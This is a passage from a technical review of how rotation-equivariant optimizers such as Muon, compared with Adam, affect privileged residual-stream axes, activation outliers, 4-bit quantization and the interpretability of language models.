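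Gao and colleagues train a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its residual activations and those of an existing dense model at every layer, so a change to one sparse coordinate can be translated into a change in the dense model. When they changed a sparse coordinate that carried the type of quotation mark, the dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. Changing a coordinate that indicated whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Because the translation into the dense model is linear, a single sparse coordinate becomes a direction that can involve all of the dense model's coordinates. The experiment is evidence that the dense model uses these features, but not that it represents them along its own coordinate axes.

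## Models trained with Muon and other rotation-equivariant optimizers

Gao and colleagues made coordinates meaningful by tying the model to its axes. The opposite approach is to train with an optimizer that treats all directions alike, so that no residual coordinate is special. SGD does this but trains language models slowly. Muon, introduced in 2024, comes close to treating all directions alike and trains quickly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models pretrained with Muon, and reports that Muon reaches the same validation loss as AdamW in about half as many steps. Most of the evidence about residual coordinates comes from Adam-trained models, so it may not apply to models like these.

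### Which optimizers ignore the axes

Singh gives a criterion for rules that compute their step Φ(G) from the current gradient G alone. Such a rule satisfies Φ(GQ) = Φ(G)Q for every rotation Q exactly when it has the form

Φ(G) = H(GGᵀ)G,

where the matrix H depends only on GGᵀ. The entries of GGᵀ are the dot products between the rows of G, and a rotation does not change them. In gradient descent, H is the identity matrix times the learning rate. Adam's first step fails the test. If G is the single row (3, 4), then H is just a number and the step has to be a multiple of (3, 4), but Adam's step is (1, 1).

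The criterion also has a version for optimizers that take the steepest step of a given size. Such an optimizer is equivariant if rotating a step does not change its measured size. An idealized Adam measures a step by its largest absolute entry, which is 4 for (3, 4) but 5 after a rotation to (5, 0). Muon treats the step as a matrix and measures the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, which is 5 in both cases.

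Singh sorted nine optimizers this way:

| Optimizer | How it turns the gradient into a step | Equivariant? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | multiplies it by the learning rate | yes |
| Scalar-Adam | divides it by one number, shared by all weights | yes |
| Muon | sets its singular values to 1 | yes |
| Shampoo | rescales it along directions computed from past gradients | yes |
| Adam, RMSProp | divide each entry by its own typical size | no |
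| Signum, Lion | keep only signs, entry by entry | no |
| Adafactor | divides each entry by a size estimated from its row and column | no |

To test the sorting, Singh used a problem with many perfect solutions, so the solution reached depends on the optimizer. The task was to recover a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from a limited set of measurements by fitting a product of two matrices. With each optimizer at its best learning rate, the relative error was at most 0.313 in every equivariant run and at least 0.337 in every other run. However, equivariance determines whether the solution depends on the axes, not how good it is. On larger matrices, Shampoo usually did worse than Adam, and signum recovered the matrix almost perfectly when it had a long enough schedule.

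Adam differs from gradient descent in ways besides its treatment of the axes. Singh built a rotation-equivariant variant of Adam that still gives different rows of weights different step sizes. It closed only about 30% of the gap in error between Adam and scalar-Adam. If a Muon-trained model is easier or harder to interpret than an Adam-trained one, the axes may therefore not be the reason.

The symmetry in these experiments acts on the dimension that two matrices share, such as the one shared by queries and keys in the transformer twins, rather than on the residual stream. Adam separated those twins at the first step. The twins trained with Muon also separated, but later in training and no further than two copies that started with a tiny random difference, so Singh attributes the drift to numerical instability.

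Rotating the residual stream multiplies the gradient of a reading matrix from the right and the gradient of a writing matrix from the left, so an optimizer must be equivariant to rotations on both sides. For example, dividing each row of the gradient by its length is equivariant for reading matrices, because the rotation preserves the lengths of their rows. It is not equivariant for writing matrices, where each row corresponds to one residual coordinate, because it rescales each coordinate separately. Gradient descent and Muon are equivariant on both sides.

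### Muon's update

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, describe the update for a weight matrix W with gradient G:

1. Update a running average of the gradient: M ← βM + (1 − β)G.
2. Write M as AΣBᵀ, its singular value decomposition. The columns of A and B are perpendicular unit vectors, and Σ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly M acts along each pair of directions.
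3. Replace every nonzero singular value with 1 and take the step W ← W − ηABᵀ.

If we rotate the stream by R, a reading matrix's average becomes MRᵀ = AΣ(RB)ᵀ. The step is then A(RB)ᵀ = ABᵀRᵀ, which is the old step rotated. A writing matrix's average becomes RM = (RA)ΣBᵀ, and its step RABᵀ is also the old step rotated. In the single-row example, Muon turns the gradient (3, 4) into the step (0.6, 0.8). If we rotate the axes so that the gradient is (5, 0), the step is (1, 0), which is the same step in the new axes.

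Computing the decomposition at every step would be too slow, so Muon approximates ABᵀ with a few Newton–Schulz iterations, which repeatedly combine M with products such as MMᵀM. The rotation cancels in these products too, because (MRᵀ)(MRᵀ)ᵀ(MRᵀ) = MMᵀMRᵀ. Singh points out that the approximation is therefore also exactly equivariant, apart from rounding.

### The axes that remain in a Muon-trained transformer

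A transformer trained "with Muon" is usually trained partly with Adam. *Token Geometry* (2026) describes Adam as the current standard for the embedding matrix and the final matrix, and notes that DeepSeek-V4 switched only its linear layers to Muon. Adam's steps in these two matrices therefore still follow the coordinate axes. The independent-rotations model of Elhage and colleagues suggests that the effect is limited, since a few matrices that favor the axes produce little alignment if the other layers do not reinforce that preference. But every layer adds to the embedding vector, so a large value in it could persist through the whole model.

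Embeddings can be trained without scaling each coordinate separately, as Adam does. *Token Geometry* proposes an optimizer called Ember, whose simplest version divides each token's gradient by the root-mean-square size of that token's row. Rotating the stream does not change this size, so the rule is equivariant. This version nearly matched Adam in a GPT-2 small model trained on web text. The result fits the rotation experiments of Tianyue Zhang and colleagues, where mixing weights within each token did no noticeable harm.

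The learned per-coordinate scales, or gains, in the normalization layers are the other source of axis preference. The OrthoAdam experiments suggested that gains can produce outliers under any optimizer. Using one scale shared by all coordinates avoids the problem. Weight decay needs no change, because shrinking every weight by the same factor commutes with rotation.

### Outliers in Muon-trained models

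Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization*, removed all of these sources at once. They combined Muon with a single-scale RMSNorm and passed the embeddings through a learned projection to redistribute their large values. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens, had an excess kurtosis of 0.04, which is what arbitrary axes would give.

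Muon alone did not achieve this. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (2025) reports, in the comparison published with its code, an excess kurtosis of 1,818.56 for an ordinary Adam model and 361.35 for a model that differed only in using Muon. The second model's label, "w/o Adam", suggests that Muon trained the embeddings too. If so, Adam cannot be responsible for the remaining kurtosis, and the normalization gains are the most likely cause, because this model kept the standard normalization.

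The same comparison gives some evidence about the size of the outliers, which kurtosis cannot measure. Rounding the models to 4 bits raised perplexity to about 80,000 for Adam and 800,000 for Muon. Park and colleagues also tried applying a Hadamard rotation before rounding, to spread each large coordinate evenly over all coordinates. The Adam model's perplexity was still about 30,000, but the Muon model's was 24.8. Rotation doesn't change a component's length, so a component much larger than everything else still causes large rounding errors after it is spread out. The Adam model probably had such a component, while the Muon model's largest component was small enough to be harmless once it was spread out.

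That inference needs caution, because accuracy after rounding depends on more than outliers. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with six optimizers and found that neither kurtosis nor the ratio of the largest to the median activation predicted accuracy after rounding. At the end of the last layer, Muon had the lowest ratio and Shampoo the highest. Both are equivariant, so equivariance alone does not keep the ratio low. The learning rate may partly explain the difference, since raising it increased the ratio for every optimizer.

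Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, compared GPT-2 models trained with AdamW and Muon using a different measure,

‖x‖₁ / (√d ‖x‖₂),

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of x and ‖x‖₂ is its length. A low value means that a few coordinates hold most of the vector. The activations of the AdamW model, especially the inputs to its linear layers, were much sparser than those of the Muon model. The measure depends on the axes and is about 0.80 for a vector in a random direction. A single coordinate with half of the squared length would lower it to about 0.59 in a stream of 768, even if the other 767 were ordinary. The difference could therefore come from outliers and need not mean that ordinary coordinates in the AdamW model carry sparse features.

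Liu and colleagues also offer a reason for the difference. An idealized Adam step changes every weight by +η or −η, so for an input x it can change each output of the layer by up to η‖x‖₁. They argue that this acts like a penalty on ‖x‖₁, which is smallest for a given length when x lies on one axis. Muon's step changes the output vector by at most η‖x‖₂, which does not depend on the axes. The argument is heuristic, but its prediction held when they derived two more optimizers from the same scheme. The inputs were sparser whenever the scheme implied a penalty on ‖x‖₁. This might be part of the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues could not identify.

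The fine-tuning comparison in *Advancing Model Refinement* (Sander, Jalaian and Dasari, 2026) is not evidence about Muon. The paper reported that models fine-tuned with Muon lost less accuracy under rounding than models fine-tuned with Adam, but according to its correction notice, the training software had silently replaced both optimizers with AdamW.

### What Muon learns

Several studies from 2026 compare what models learn with Muon to what they learn with Adam and SGD. The studies measure robustness, transfer to new tasks and simplicity bias, but not interpretability.

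Ruan and colleagues report the results most favorable to Muon. They trained GPT-2-style models with 124 and 354 million parameters on web text, along with several image models. The Muon models coped better with corrupted inputs and adapted better to new tasks. Linear probes separated the correct answer from the alternatives by a wider margin at nearly every layer, a mild sign that directions in a Muon model are easier to read. The hidden states also had a higher effective rank, meaning their variance was spread over more directions, and the top few directions held a smaller share of it. These two measures do not depend on the axes, so they are better evidence than kurtosis that Muon makes the dominant components smaller instead of only moving them off the coordinates.

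Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) examine a drawback of Muon in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. Gradient descent has a simplicity bias, meaning it learns the strongest pattern in the data first and weaker ones later. In a two-layer linear network, gradient descent learns a pattern of strength s in time proportional to 1/s. A simplified Muon learns all patterns at the same speed, so it finishes learning the weaker ones first.

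Their clearest experiment used a network with seven input sources and seven output destinations. Each source encoded the same four items in its own way, and the network had to map each item to a fixed output. Training covered only 14 of the 49 source-destination pairs. With SGD, the network also gave the right outputs for the other 35 pairs, and its shared layer had a rank of about 4, one dimension per item. With the simplified Muon, the network fit the training pairs perfectly but failed on the rest, and its shared layer had a much higher rank.

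An interpretability researcher would prefer the SGD network because one representation of the four items explains every combination. The Muon network seems to have memorized the combinations separately, so an explanation of one may not apply to another. Liu and colleagues also found signs that Muon favored memorization over learning general patterns in a synthetic language task.

SGD's advantage over Muon depends on the data. Dragutinović and colleagues trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, with an added pixel whose position also indicated the digit. The SGD model relied on the digit's shape for longer, while the Muon model came to rely mainly on the pixel. When they made the pixel brighter, the ranking reversed, because the pixel was then the stronger pattern and SGD learned it first. Singh found a similar dependence in matrix recovery. Muon did better than gradient descent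 on targets of exactly low rank, but worse once more than about 4% of the target's squared size lay outside its three main directions.

SGD and Muon are both equivariant, but SGD has a simplicity bias that Muon lacks, so we cannot expect equivariant training to produce one kind of feature. For large language models, the relevant comparison is between Muon and Adam, because SGD is not a realistic alternative, and Adam also lacks SGD's simplicity bias. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* starts from an earlier result that, in a two-dimensional classification problem, gradient descent learns a straight boundary between the classes while Adam learns a better, bent one. Rotating the data by less than 6 degrees was enough to make Adam's boundary straight too. What Adam learns can therefore depend on how the data are oriented relative to the axes, which equivariant optimizers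 avoid.

### Easier or harder to interpret?

Most of the common measurements that outliers distort do not depend on the axes. Rotating the activations leaves the cosine between two vectors unchanged, and the principal components rotate with the data. A component that varies 20 times as much as everything else will therefore dominate both, whether or not it lies on a coordinate. The training objective of a sparse autoencoder does not depend on the axes either. This weakens the main reason to expect equivariant training to help, which is that it removes outliers.

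Moving a large component off the axes without shrinking it would make the analyst's work harder. Timkey and van Schijndel repaired cosine similarity in BERT by standardizing each coordinate, which works because the large variation is in a few coordinates. If the same variation were spread over all 768 coordinates, standardizing would do almost nothing. The analyst would first have to find the component's direction, for example as the top principal component, and remove it. Training a sparse autoencoder with Adam could also become harder, just as it could if the activations were randomly rotated.

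The case that Muon makes models easier to interpret therefore rests on it shrinking the large components, not on its equivariance. The smaller share of variance in the top directions and the rounding results of Park and colleagues both suggest that it does shrink them, but neither study tested whether cosines, principal components or autoencoders improved.

Equivariant training would also remove the reason to treat coordinates as units. If nothing in the architecture or training favors the axes, the coordinates are a set of random directions. Their top-scoring texts may still look coherent, as those of random directions did in BERT, but researchers would know in advance that this isn't evidence that the coordinates are meaningful. In a study comparing learned features with coordinates, the coordinates would serve as the random-direction control.

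However, researchers would lose a set of candidate units that they can use without having to search for them. The loss looks small for ordinary coordinates, because coordinates did little better than random axes in the rotation test of de Varda and colleagues. Outlier coordinates are more useful. Mao and colleagues could trace Llama's massive activations to one input coordinate and one MLP neuron partly because the signal lay on a coordinate axis. In a model trained with a rotation-equivariant optimizer, a researcher would have to find the direction first. This is easy for something as large as a massive activation, because subtracting the average vector of ordinary tokens from that of the first token would reveal the direction.

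For interpretability, differences in the features a Muon model learns could matter more than its lack of privileged axes. If the variance in a Muon model is spread over more directions, a sparse autoencoder with the same number of active features will probably reconstruct less of it. If the model also stores special cases separately where one trained with another optimizer would learn a shared rule, there will be more to explain. The evidence for this second possibility comes from small synthetic tasks, mostly comparing Muon with SGD, so it is weak evidence about how large language models trained with Muon differ from those trained with Adam.

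Many interpretability methods would be unaffected if the residual stream had no special coordinates. Linear probes with an L2 penalty, differences between class averages and distributed alignment search all look for directions and don't depend on the choice of coordinates. MLP neurons still have a preferred basis, whichever optimizer trains the weights.

Muon could still change the neurons. The activations of MLP neurons are the inputs to the matrix that writes to the residual stream, and Liu and colleagues argue that Adam pushes such inputs to be sparse. If this makes each neuron respond to fewer things, neurons in Muon-trained models would be active more often and harder to describe. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina found that sparsely active neurons were easier to describe, but they enforced the sparsity directly, so their result may not carry over to the weaker effect of an optimizer.

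### No direct comparison yet

No published study appears to have compared the interpretability of matched language models trained with Muon and with Adam. The closest work is *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026), which examines small models with 128 residual coordinates that first learn to generalize and later lose their accuracy. In one run, the readout matrix saved at step 17,200 gave the right answer for only 14% of the collapsed residual vectors, while the one from step 17,493 gave it for 96%. The vectors still contained the answers, but not in the directions that the earlier matrix read. The finding concerns drift between the residual stream and its readout and does not involve individual coordinates.

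Comparing the features that autoencoders learn from Muon and Adam models would require accounting for how much those features vary with the autoencoder's random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B from different random seeds, shared only 30% of them. If an autoencoder trained on a Muon model and one trained on an Adam model had few features in common, that alone would not show that the optimizers had produced different features.
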